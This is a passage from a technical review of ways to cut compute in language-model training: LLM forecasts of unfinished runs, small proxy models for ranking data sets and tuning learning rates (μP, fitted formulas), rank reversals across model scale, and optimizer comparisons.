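Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasts lead to better decisions by replaying ten pretraining sweeps from two open projects, Marin and DCLM. In each replay, they continued m of the sweep's n runs after 20% of training and stopped the others, which takes 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n of the compute needed to train all of them fully. The target was a final loss that, on average, exceeded the sweep's best by no more than 1% of the gap between its best and worst final losses.

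The baseline kept the runs with the lowest last observed loss. It met the target by keeping a quarter of each Marin sweep and half of each DCLM sweep. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts met it with one run per sweep:

| | Marin (6 sweeps, 63 runs) | DCLM (4 sweeps, 22 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with the baseline, as a share of training every run | 44.1% | 63.1% |
| Compute with forecasts, as a share of training every run | 29.3% | 36.2% |
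| Reduction from the baseline | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Savings factor over the baseline | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Savings factor over training every run | 3.4 | 2.8 |

These savings are uncertain because they come from a replay of ten finished sweeps, and the Marin result only just met the target. The replay tested keeping one run, a quarter of the runs or half of them, so the baseline might also have met the target with a number in between. Claude Opus 5 had higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Marin sweeps (0.80 against 0.75), but the single run it picked finished 19% of the range away from the best. On the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were currently ahead, and no forecaster was significantly better than that baseline on any set of sweeps.

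A forecast with higher skill can still lead to a worse choice of run, because much of the forecast error may be shared by every run in the sweep, and shared error doesn't change their ranking. Suppose three runs have losses of 3.10, 3.05 and 3.00 and will end at 2.80, 2.75 and 2.70. Repeating each run's last value is off by 0.30 every time and has zero skill, but it ranks the runs perfectly. Forecasts of 2.76, 2.71 and 2.74 are each off by only 0.04, a skill of 0.87, but they favor the second run when the third ends with the lowest loss.

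Zhao and colleagues simulated this on the recorded sweeps. When errors were independent from run to run, a forecaster needed a skill of about 0.95 on the final loss to safely keep only one pretraining run. Below about 0.8, it needed more compute than the baseline. Most of the real forecasters behaved as if their errors were independent, so the DCLM and Marin savings may be partly due to luck.

Forecasts have a clearer advantage when the researcher knows about a change that hasn't yet affected the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, in some runs freezing or unfreezing part of the network after the observed first 20% of training. Freezing raised the final loss and unfreezing lowered it. Given a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in all 36 pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 35, while choosing the run with the lower current loss was right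 54% of the time. Without the descriptions, both models were close to chance. However, the effects were large, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in loss, and all came from the same kind of change.

Asking an LLM which of two runs will end lower may also work better than comparing two separate forecasts. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 24 recorded pretraining and fine-tuning sweeps, after 6%, 10% and 20% of training. On average, the run leading at that point finished 5.0% of the range from the best result, compared with 3.3% for the runs GPT-5.6 Sol chose and 2.7% for those Claude Opus 5 chose. Neither model's improvement over keeping the leader was statistically significant. There was little room for improvement, since the early leader went on to win in 51 of the 72 cases.

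The forecasts cost little compared with large runs. A call that includes the curves of related runs costs about $0.05, while a full run of the billion-parameter model costs $370. But at the same GPU price, one of the 124-million-parameter runs costs only about $0.09, so a forecast would cost more than half as much as the run.

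## Using small models to choose settings and data for large ones

Shrinking the model usually saves more compute than shortening the run, because a smaller model trains on less text too. If a researcher gives every model k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and the cost formula becomes

C ≈ 6kN²

A proxy model with a tenth of the parameters then takes a hundredth of the compute.

Researchers apply results from small models to large ones in three ways. They can rank the options at one small size and assume the order holds for the large model. They can train models with each option at several sizes, fit a scaling law, and compare the options' predicted results for the large model. For hyperparameters such as the learning rate, they can also rescale the network by a rule designed to keep the best values the same as the network grows.

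### Ranking data sets at one size

DataDecide is the most extensive public test of the simple ranking method and the source of the earlier figure of about 80% correct pairs for models with 150 million parameters. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models for it, using 25 data sets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. The training took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

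Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points to the decision accuracy. Spending the compute on a finished run of a small model or an unfinished run of a larger one made little difference. The benchmark mattered much more. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the only models that predicted rankings better than chance were partly trained ones of the target size.

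Training a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% of the compute of a target run, so training one on each of the 25 data sets takes as much compute as 0.56 target runs. Training a full-size model on each data set would take the compute of 25 target runs, or 44 times as much.

How often small runs get the order right depends on how much the data sets differ and how noisy the runs are. Let S be the standard deviation of the true scores across data sets, and σ the standard deviation between repeat runs. If both are normally distributed and the true differences are the same at both sizes, the share of pairs in the right order is

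1/2 + arctan(S/σ)/π

This is 75% when S equals σ, 85% when S is twice σ and 90% when it is three times σ. A measure that widens the spread between data sets or reduces the noise can therefore save compute.

### Why fitting a trend didn't help

Ranking data sets at one small model size fails when one data set overtakes another between that size and the large one. A scaling law could in principle predict the change in order. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law, using between 3 and 14 model sizes. Their standard version predicts loss L from compute C with L = A/C^α + E, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss into benchmark accuracy. At equal compute, none of the eight gave better decisions than ranking at a single size.

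Extrapolation magnifies noise, which probably explains part of this. Suppose a score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a researcher trains a model on each data set with 1 and with 10 units of compute to predict the score at 1,000 units. If the two measured scores are y₁ and y₂, the prediction is y₁ + 3(y₂ − y₁), or 3y₂ − 2y₁. Its standard deviation is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 times that of a single run. If S is three times σ and the trends are parallel, ranking the data sets by their 10-unit runs orders 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for ranking by the extrapolated scores.

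A fitted law is therefore worth its extra runs only if the trends cross often enough to outweigh the noise the fit adds. Magnusson and colleagues saw many crossings in their fitted trends but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Choosing the runs more carefully, as SL² does, might improve the fit, but none of the eight methods did so.

### Probabilities instead of right answers

Small models often score near zero or near guessing level on a benchmark, and such scores are of little use for comparing training data. Suppose a question has four possible answers. A model trained on data set A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20, a model trained on data set B gives it 0.28, and both give one of the wrong answers 0.35. Both models get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but the higher probability on the correct answer is evidence in favor of B.

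Magnusson and colleagues ranked the data sets by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On many benchmarks, this reduced the noise or widened the spread. Decision accuracy passed 80% on several of them with 0.01% of the target run's compute, including on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On two sets of programming problems that the small models could hardly solve, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%.

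The advantage disappeared as the proxies grew, and plain accuracy was usually the better guide once the proxies used more than about a tenth of the target's compute. Probabilities also did not predict which data would give the best accuracy on two math benchmarks.

A small model's accuracy can even move in the opposite direction from a larger model's. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) followed models trained on increasing amounts of the same data. On a set of competition math problems, models with 13 and 32 billion parameters improved steadily, while a 1-billion-parameter model's scores were noisy and drifted downwards.

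Their remedy, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts each token of a worked solution written by a much stronger model, and gives more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about. Proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters ranked the DataDecide data sets with 80.8% accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks. Ranking by answer probabilities or benchmark accuracy took at least 100 times as much compute to match rBridge's accuracy.

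Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also score small models on worked solutions, but their method needs only the solution's text. The solution can therefore come from a person or from a model whose probabilities are not public. Their best measure on DataDecide checks whether each token of the solution is among the small model's five most likely predictions, and gives common tokens more weight. They suggest this works because a model too small to solve a problem can still follow someone else's solution.

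| Measure on the small models | Compute per data set, as a share of the target run | Compute for all 25, in target runs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy at 150 million parameters | 2% | 0.56 | about 80% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.01% | 0.0025 | above 80% on several benchmarks |
| rBridge | under 1% | under 0.25 | 80.8% on two benchmarks |
| Top-five agreement with a worked solution | 0.001% | 0.00025 | above 85% |

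Patel and colleagues report that ranking by benchmark accuracy takes about 10,000 times as much compute to match their result. Much of this factor comes from accuracy being a weak baseline, since ranking by the probability of the correct answer already gives good decisions with 0.01% of the target model's compute. They also chose their measure from 80 candidates after seeing how each performed, so a new user should expect a worse result. In a separate test on 18 finished models and hard reasoning tasks, the best single measure had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the true order when chosen using the answers, and 0.54 when chosen using other tasks.

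The 10,000-fold factor also overstates the effect on a whole project. Matching the new measure with benchmark accuracy takes more than a tenth of a target run's compute per data set, or about 2.5 target runs for all 25. Including the final run, the project takes 3.5 target runs with benchmark accuracy and 1.0 with the new measure, a 3.5-fold reduction. A researcher would have to test many more data sets to gain more than that.

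### How far down the agreement goes

DataDecide covers only one target size and mostly simple multiple-choice questions. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter model on six test sets. They used ten training sets, including six from single sources such as Wikipedia. Models with 57 million parameters used 0.6% of the large model's compute, and their losses generally tracked its losses closely. With 40-million-parameter models, which used 0.3%, the relationship stayed strong on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test factual questions.

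On two benchmarks, the proxies' losses correlated with the large model's even though the proxies answered no better than chance, which is further evidence for using continuous measures such as loss. But Khaddaj and colleagues report correlations rather than the share of correct decisions, and their training sets differ so much that they are easier to rank than several filtered versions of the same web text.

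Picking individual training documents seems to need a larger proxy. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to estimate how much each document would help on a given task, then trained the large model on the documents with the highest estimates. The benefit began to shrink when the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute, but the selected data was still much better than a random sample.

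### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Researchers can only hope that the ranking of datasets holds as the model grows, but they have a theory of what changes for the learning rate. The width n of a network is the number of units in each layer. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies n inputs by weights and adds the results. At the start of training, the weights are random and the terms largely cancel, so networks start with weights of size about 1/√n to keep the size of the sum near 1.

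Updates don't cancel in the same way. Adam, the update rule behind AdamW, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the input. For a similar input, the n small changes all push the sum the same way, so one update can change it by about

n × η

With η = 0.001, the change is 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. An update that moderately corrects the original value in the narrow network outweighs it in the wide one. Dividing the wide network's learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.26.

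But the same division would be wrong for the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum over the width. Its output changes by about η per update in a network of any width, so dividing its learning rate by 16 would make it learn 16 times more slowly. A single learning rate for the whole network is a compromise between the embedding layer and the layers that do sum over the width, and the best compromise shifts with width.

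Maximal update parameterization, or μP, adjusts each kind of layer differently as a network gets wider. The learning rate of hidden layers is inversely proportional to width, while that of the embedding layer stays constant. μP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and scales down the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A researcher can then tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one, which is called μTransfer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof that the learning rate transfers across widths, published in 2026 for simple linear networks.

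*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, which needs a small network whose best settings already match those of a very wide one but whose loss is still much worse. Without that gap in loss, there would be no reason to train the large network. The paper reports finding such networks in experiments but notes that the theory doesn't explain why they exist.

### What μTransfer saved

The cleanest comparison in *Tensor Programs V* used a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same compute covered 5 random configurations at full size or, with μTransfer, 64 at a quarter of the width, so each small trial used about 8% of the compute of a full run. Over 25 repeats, the median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with tuning at full size. The difference in reliability was larger. The bottom quarter of searches scored 35.27 or lower with μTransfer and 33.62 or lower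 at full size. When the researchers copied the settings without μP's rescaling, the full-size model diverged in training.

"Tensor Programs V" tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by testing 256 configurations on a 13-million-parameter proxy. Each test took about 0.4% of the compute of a full run, so the whole search took about as much as one full run. The chosen settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings.

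A hyperparameter search on a 40-million-parameter proxy lowered the validation loss of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2.03 to 1.98, and the search used 7% as much compute as the full run. However, the two large runs also differed in attention method and numerical precision, so the hyperparameters may account for only part of the improvement. Neither of these comparisons shows how close the transferred settings came to the best possible ones.

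μTransfer doesn't cover everything. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer across depth, batch size and training length rests on experiments, not on the theory, and it generally worked only when the proxy had a width of at least about 256 and trained for at least about 5,000 steps.

Most of μP's advantage may come from one rule, its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between μP and the standard setup and tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Raising only the embedding layer's learning rate made the standard setup transfer about as well as μP. Lowering that rate in μP brought back the standard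 setup's instability. They trained each configuration only once, all on the same data set.

Kalra and Barkeshli also approximate the cost of a wrong learning rate. Close to the best rate η*, the loss is about

L = L* + ½H(log₂ η − log₂ η*)²

where L* is the lowest loss and H measures how sharply the loss rises on either side. A rate that is wrong by a factor of 4 therefore costs four times as much as one that is wrong by a factor of 2. Transfer is robust if this penalty becomes less important as the network grows. It did with a fixed number of training steps, but in runs where the training text grew with the model, weight decay removed most of that robustness.

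### Fitting the learning rate instead

The theory behind μP assumes a fixed number of training steps as the network grows, but larger models usually train for longer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP therefore doesn't directly cover increases in training data. It argues that the quantity to carry over is an effective learning rate that combines the learning rate with weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues' timescale τ, described above, combines the same two settings.

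Another approach is to measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula. Zhou and colleagues tested seven learning rates on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 120 billion tokens. They used power laws to extend the loss curves to longer training and arrived at

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Doubling the parameters lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by 22%. Going from 3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens to 12 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens lowers it by 55%.

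They then compared the formula with an extended version of μTransfer on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The models had 4 and 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula's learning rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase of learning-rate decay, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the formula and 42.2% with μTransfer. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. Gaps this small in a single pair of runs could be due to chance, but the formula's models were also ahead through most of training.

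If the share of parameters that are active is similar at every size, each run used to fit the formula took between 1% and 6% of the compute of the 12-billion-parameter run, and all 28 together took roughly as much as that run. A μTransfer trial that trained a 2-billion-parameter proxy on 200 billion tokens took about 7%. The comparison shows which of two learning rates worked better, but only a full-size sweep would show how far either was from the best one.

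Zhou and colleagues attribute the result partly to changes in network design. Their models normalize the inputs to the attention scores, which keeps the scores from growing with width. When they removed this step, the instability that μP was designed to prevent came back. They also tuned separate learning rates for different parts of the network, including the embedding layer, and gained almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding, but the two studies used different architectures, and Zhou and colleagues' standard setup was already stable.

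A fitted formula can fail badly outside the range of its data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) applied a published formula to models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, much smaller than the models used to fit it. The predicted learning rates were 2.4 to 6.6 times too high, with a median of about 4.

### Choosing the size of the next test

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization chooses the proxy's size for each experiment, whereas the methods described so far fix it in advance. Its Gaussian process takes model size and training length as additional inputs, so it can estimate how strongly results at one size predict results at another.

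Take candidate B from the earlier example, with a predicted loss of 3.02 at full size, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a best loss so far of 3.00. A small run of B can't beat that loss directly, but it changes the prediction for B's full run. If results at the small size have a correlation of ρ with results at full size, the prediction shifts by an amount with standard deviation ρσ. Putting ρσ in place of σ in the formula for expected improvement gives the value of the small run:

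| Size of the test | Compute, in full runs | Correlation with the full run | Expected improvement | Expected improvement per full run of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.009 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The method runs the small test first because it yields by far the most information per unit of compute. Repeating it would add little, since the first run already provides most of what that size can show. If B still looks promising, the medium test then yields the most for its compute, and the full run comes last. When results at different sizes are only weakly correlated, the method moves to larger models sooner.

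Yen and colleagues, whose simulator showed a 3.3-fold saving over random search, expected this kind of progression from small to large. They also point out that the two kinds of fidelity differ, because a longer run includes the results of every shorter one, while a run at one model size gives no results for other sizes.

They trained a small neural network on half of the 1-billion-parameter runs to predict the losses of the other half. For Wikipedia text, its R² was 0.75, and it rose to 0.96 when they added the 700-million-parameter runs. Adding even smaller models didn't improve it further. This limits the compute saved, because a 700-million-parameter run takes about 70% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run on the same amount of text. Shorter runs were more useful for the same total compute, with 32 runs of 85 steps giving an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for 16 runs of 196 steps.

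### Tuning reinforcement learning on a small model

In reinforcement learning, a smaller model also saves compute when it generates its attempts at each task. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, combined small proxies with successive halving and Bayesian optimization. Their method picks the configuration and training length with the highest expected improvement per hour. It always runs shorter trials on a proxy of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and full-length trials on the target model.

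They tuned six hyperparameters of a 7-billion-parameter model and gave each method 48 hours per task:

| Method | Average time per trial | Trials that fit in 48 hours | Average accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings, no search | – | – | 75.9% |
| Random search | 8.8 hours | 5 | 77.6% |
| BOHB | 2.2 hours | 21 | 78.1% |
| Small proxy and early stopping | 0.59 hours | 81 | 79.7% |

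An average trial took 6.7% as long as a random-search trial and 27% as long as a BOHB trial. The proxy accounts for only part of the higher accuracy. On one set of math problems, the full method reached 88.2%, and the version without the proxy reached 86.9%.

To check whether the proxy ranks configurations correctly, Chen and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter model with the same five configurations. Spearman's ρ was 0.90 and Kendall's τ was 0.80, so 9 of the 10 pairs were in the right order. This is weak evidence because there were only five configurations, and a random ordering would do at least as well about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orderings).

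They also found that learning rates above 0.000005 could work well on the proxy but cause the large model to overfit. In general, hyperparameters with little effect on performance transferred better than influential ones such as the learning rate.

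## When small experiments pick the wrong winner

One kind of rank reversal occurs when the best learning rate for a small model is high enough to make a large model's training unstable. More careful measurement can prevent only some reversals.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose two training methods follow these scaling laws, where C is compute in multiples of a pilot run:

L_A = 1.8 + 4C^(−0.20)

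L_B = 1.8 + 3C^(−0.15)

At the pilot scale, C = 1 and B wins by a full unit of loss. But A's excess over 1.8 shrinks faster as compute grows. The curves meet where 4C^(−0.20) = 3C^(−0.15), which gives C^0.05 = 4/3 and

C = (4/3)^20 ≈ 315

| Compute C | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method | Compute the other method needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 4.80 | B | 4.2 times as much |
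| 100 | 3.39 | 3.30 | B | 1.3 times as much |
| 315 | 3.07 | 3.07 | Tie | The same |
| 10,000 | 2.43 | 2.55 | A | 3.2 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 2.18 | A | 15 times as much |

If the training text grows in proportion to the model, 315 times the compute means a model about 18 times as large. The crossing point depends heavily on the size of the early lead and on the exponents. If A's excess were only 10% larger than B's at the pilot scale, instead of 33%, A would overtake B at C = 6.7. If the gap were still 33% but the exponents differed by 0.01 instead of 0.05, B would stay ahead until C reached about 3 × 10¹², far beyond any practical run.

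A second pair of pilot runs at C = 10 would show the trend. A's excess there would be only 19% larger than B's, and if this gap kept shrinking at the same rate, the curves would cross at C = 315. But this prediction requires knowing that the floor is 1.8, and noise in the small runs shifts the estimated crossing point.

### How often to repeat scarce text

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, measured reversals of this kind. They considered a researcher with only 100 million tokens of valuable text who must decide how many times to repeat it during training. The valuable text made up 80% of the training tokens in every run and general web text made up the rest, so more repetitions also meant a longer run. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so unfinished decay could not have caused the reversals.

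With text derived from Wikipedia, the losses were:

| Repetitions | 35 million parameters | 80 million parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.005 | 2.905 | −0.100 |
| 36 | 2.941 | 3.044 | +0.103 |

The smaller model did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, by 0.064 nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), but the larger model did better with 24, by 0.139 nat. This may be because larger models memorize repeated text more readily, but Wang and Kanamori didn't establish the cause.

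They state the condition for a reversal exactly. Let m be the small-scale lead of option b over option a, and let δ be the change in each option's loss from the small model to the large one. The large model favors a when

δ(b) − δ(a) > m

Here the left side is 0.103 − (−0.100) = 0.203 and m is 0.064, so the ranking reverses and the new lead is 0.203 − 0.064 = 0.139. Repeating the small runs improves the estimate of m but gives no information about δ. Repeat runs at 35 million parameters had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004, so the estimate of m was already precise, and a researcher could have trained many more small models and still chosen 36.

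Picking the wrong winner in a small experiment can waste compute and make the larger model worse. On a collection of mathematics and code, 16 repetitions were slightly better than 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions were better by 0.524 nat in one experiment and 0.509 in another, and used half the training tokens.

Wang and Kanamori address this by using the trend across model sizes to make a short list of repetition counts. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measured how far each count's loss was above the lowest loss. They fitted a straight line to each count's gaps against the logarithm of model size, extended it to the target size and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. On both medical papers and court opinions, these three included the best of the seven counts at 520 million parameters. Keeping the three best counts at 80 million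 parameters instead gave results that were worse by 0.213 and 0.658 nat.

The small runs and the three finalists would take 34.4% of the compute needed to train all seven repetition counts at 520 million parameters, a savings factor of 2.9. Part of the savings comes from the finalists' low repetition counts, which make their runs short.

Whether the best amount of repetition rises or falls with model size depends on the experiment's design. Wang and Kanamori mention a concurrent study that kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and found that larger models performed best with slightly more repetition, so Wang and Kanamori's numbers aren't a general rule for how often to repeat text.

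### Proxies with the wrong learning rate

Some reversals have little to do with size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained more than 20,000 models to compare 23 ways of preparing training data. Researchers usually train all their proxies with the same hyperparameters to make the comparison fair. But whoever trains the large model will tune its hyperparameters for the chosen data, so what matters is which data set is best after tuning.

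When data sets are compared at a single fixed learning rate, the winner can depend on the rate chosen, even if the model size stays the same. On a 125-million-parameter model, the web data set DCLM beat a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates, but the stricter version won at a slightly higher learning rate.

Across all 23 data sets, small proxy models trained at standard learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with larger, individually tuned models. Choosing data with these proxies could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best available. When the learning rate was small enough, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than usual and require no extra compute.

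The explanation starts from a single update with learning rate η. It changes the validation loss by approximately

−aη + bη²

The number a measures how well the update from the training text matches the update that would most help on the validation text. The number b measures how much the curvature of the loss surface works against a large step. Take two hypothetical data sets, one with a = 2.0 and b = 6, and the other with a = 1.8 and b = 2:

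| Learning rate in the example | Change in loss, first data set | Change in loss, second data set | Better data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0194 | −0.0178 | First |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.16 | Second |

At a small learning rate, the η² term is negligible and the data set with the better match wins, but at a larger rate, curvature can reverse the order. Curvature depends on the model and its settings, while the ranking of data sets by match tends to stay the same across model sizes.

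This argument covers only one step and doesn't explain why the match should predict the result of a full, well-tuned run. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this link for random feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two data sets are very likely to rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide model. For real language models, the evidence is the measured correlations, which come from targets with at most 1 billion parameters that saw each text only once. The method therefore remains untested for choices such as the repetition counts above.

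The result also makes it harder to interpret DataDecide's finding that its proxies ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. DataDecide used one fixed training setup for every data set, at both small and large scale, so its target ranking may itself differ from the ranking after tuning.

### Do better optimizers lose their advantage?

Better optimizers save compute on every run, but researchers usually discover and test them on small models. Wen and colleagues found that the savings shrink as models grow. The fastest optimizers in their test, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's weights as a matrix, while AdamW adjusts every weight separately. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match them at 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

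Some earlier papers had claimed speedups of twofold or more. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to poorly tuned baselines. In a popular setup based on GPT-3, raising AdamW's learning rate alone made a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast.

The length of training also changed the ranking. Muon was the best choice for small models at around 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at around 160.

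Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the shrinking trend. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used μP to set the learning rates of larger models and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, Soap and a third matrix method, Shampoo, then kept a savings factor of about 1.4 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

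AdamW's rule for scaling the learning rate with network width doesn't suit Muon. AdamW needs a lower learning rate in the hidden layers of a wider network, but Muon already controls the size of its updates, so its best rate there stays roughly constant. If Muon follows AdamW's rule, tripling the width leaves it with a third of the right rate. When Qiu and colleagues applied that rule to Muon, its savings factor at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

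This doesn't show that Wen and colleagues made the same mistake. They fitted a separate formula for each optimizer's hyperparameters, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked only the AdamW formula against a full search. It came within 0.003 of the best loss. The two studies also differ in their training setups. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 0.12 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million and trained some models for much longer.

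*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, supports the idea that the shrinking advantage can be restored. The researchers replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon had a savings factor of about 1.1 in training tokens, while Muon with Hyperball had a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 that grew with the length of training. An 8-billion-parameter run finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the hyperparameters of both runs by hand.

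*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon's results got worse as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon did well in every setting. Some simpler methods that had beaten AdamW with large batches lost that advantage at 720 million parameters.

Poor tuning can even make a growing advantage look like a shrinking one. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon that weakens its weight decay as the learning rate falls. At one shared setting of learning rate and weight decay, the new version had a savings factor of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. After separate tuning of both, the factor was 1.03. Xin then repeated the comparison on larger models, measuring loss in bits per byte of text:

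| Active parameters | Gap at the shared setting | Gap after tuning | Share of the gap left after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The real advantage was growing, but the gap at the shared setting shrank because that setting happened to suit ordinary Muon better in larger models. The advantage may not keep growing, since these are tiny models and the two larger sizes had only one run per setting.

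A lower loss per training step doesn't always save time or lead to a better finished model. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generation models, Muon kept its per-step lead over AdamW from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning. With enough pretraining data, AdamW's models outperformed Muon's, and larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter.

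### Did the biggest advances need large experiments?

If the most valuable ideas work only at large scale, searching with small models will miss them. A group at the University of Chicago argued that the most valuable ideas have historically been of this kind. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, summarizes the work.

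They sorted past advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small models but help much more in large ones. From published results, they estimated savings factors of 20 to 50 for the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed had factors below 2 in training operations.

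They then trained two small language models, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each and measured the savings factor of several changes:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps signals at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
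| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when generating text | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, where each token draws on fewer others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the last two as compute-dependent, and both improved with size. But neither beat the unmodified model, so the experiment didn't show a payoff at scale. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. At the larger size, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42 and the unmodified model with 3.54. By the study's definition, a lower loss in the same number of steps means a savings factor of at least 1, but the reported factor is 0.96.

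The experiment didn't test the transformer's advantage over older designs or mixture-of-experts models, so the claim about the biggest advances rests on the literature. Readers of Josephson's article objected that this literature supports the opposite conclusion. The original papers on the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all used runs of around 10¹⁹ operations, about a twentieth of the billion-parameter run in this report's cost example. Sanderson and colleagues' own figures fit this objection, since the smaller of the first two transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and matched a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

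The readers also argued that small experiments can find a gain whose size changes with scale, as long as the change is predictable. Multi-query attention is meant to reduce memory use during text generation, which training loss doesn't measure and a researcher can calculate without training a large model.

Josephson had anticipated part of this in a reply to Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress. Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal effects that other researchers can't see. Sanderson and colleagues accept that such advances may first appear in small experiments. Their remaining claim is that confirming an advance and getting its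 full benefit can take a lot of compute, which matters for long-run gains.

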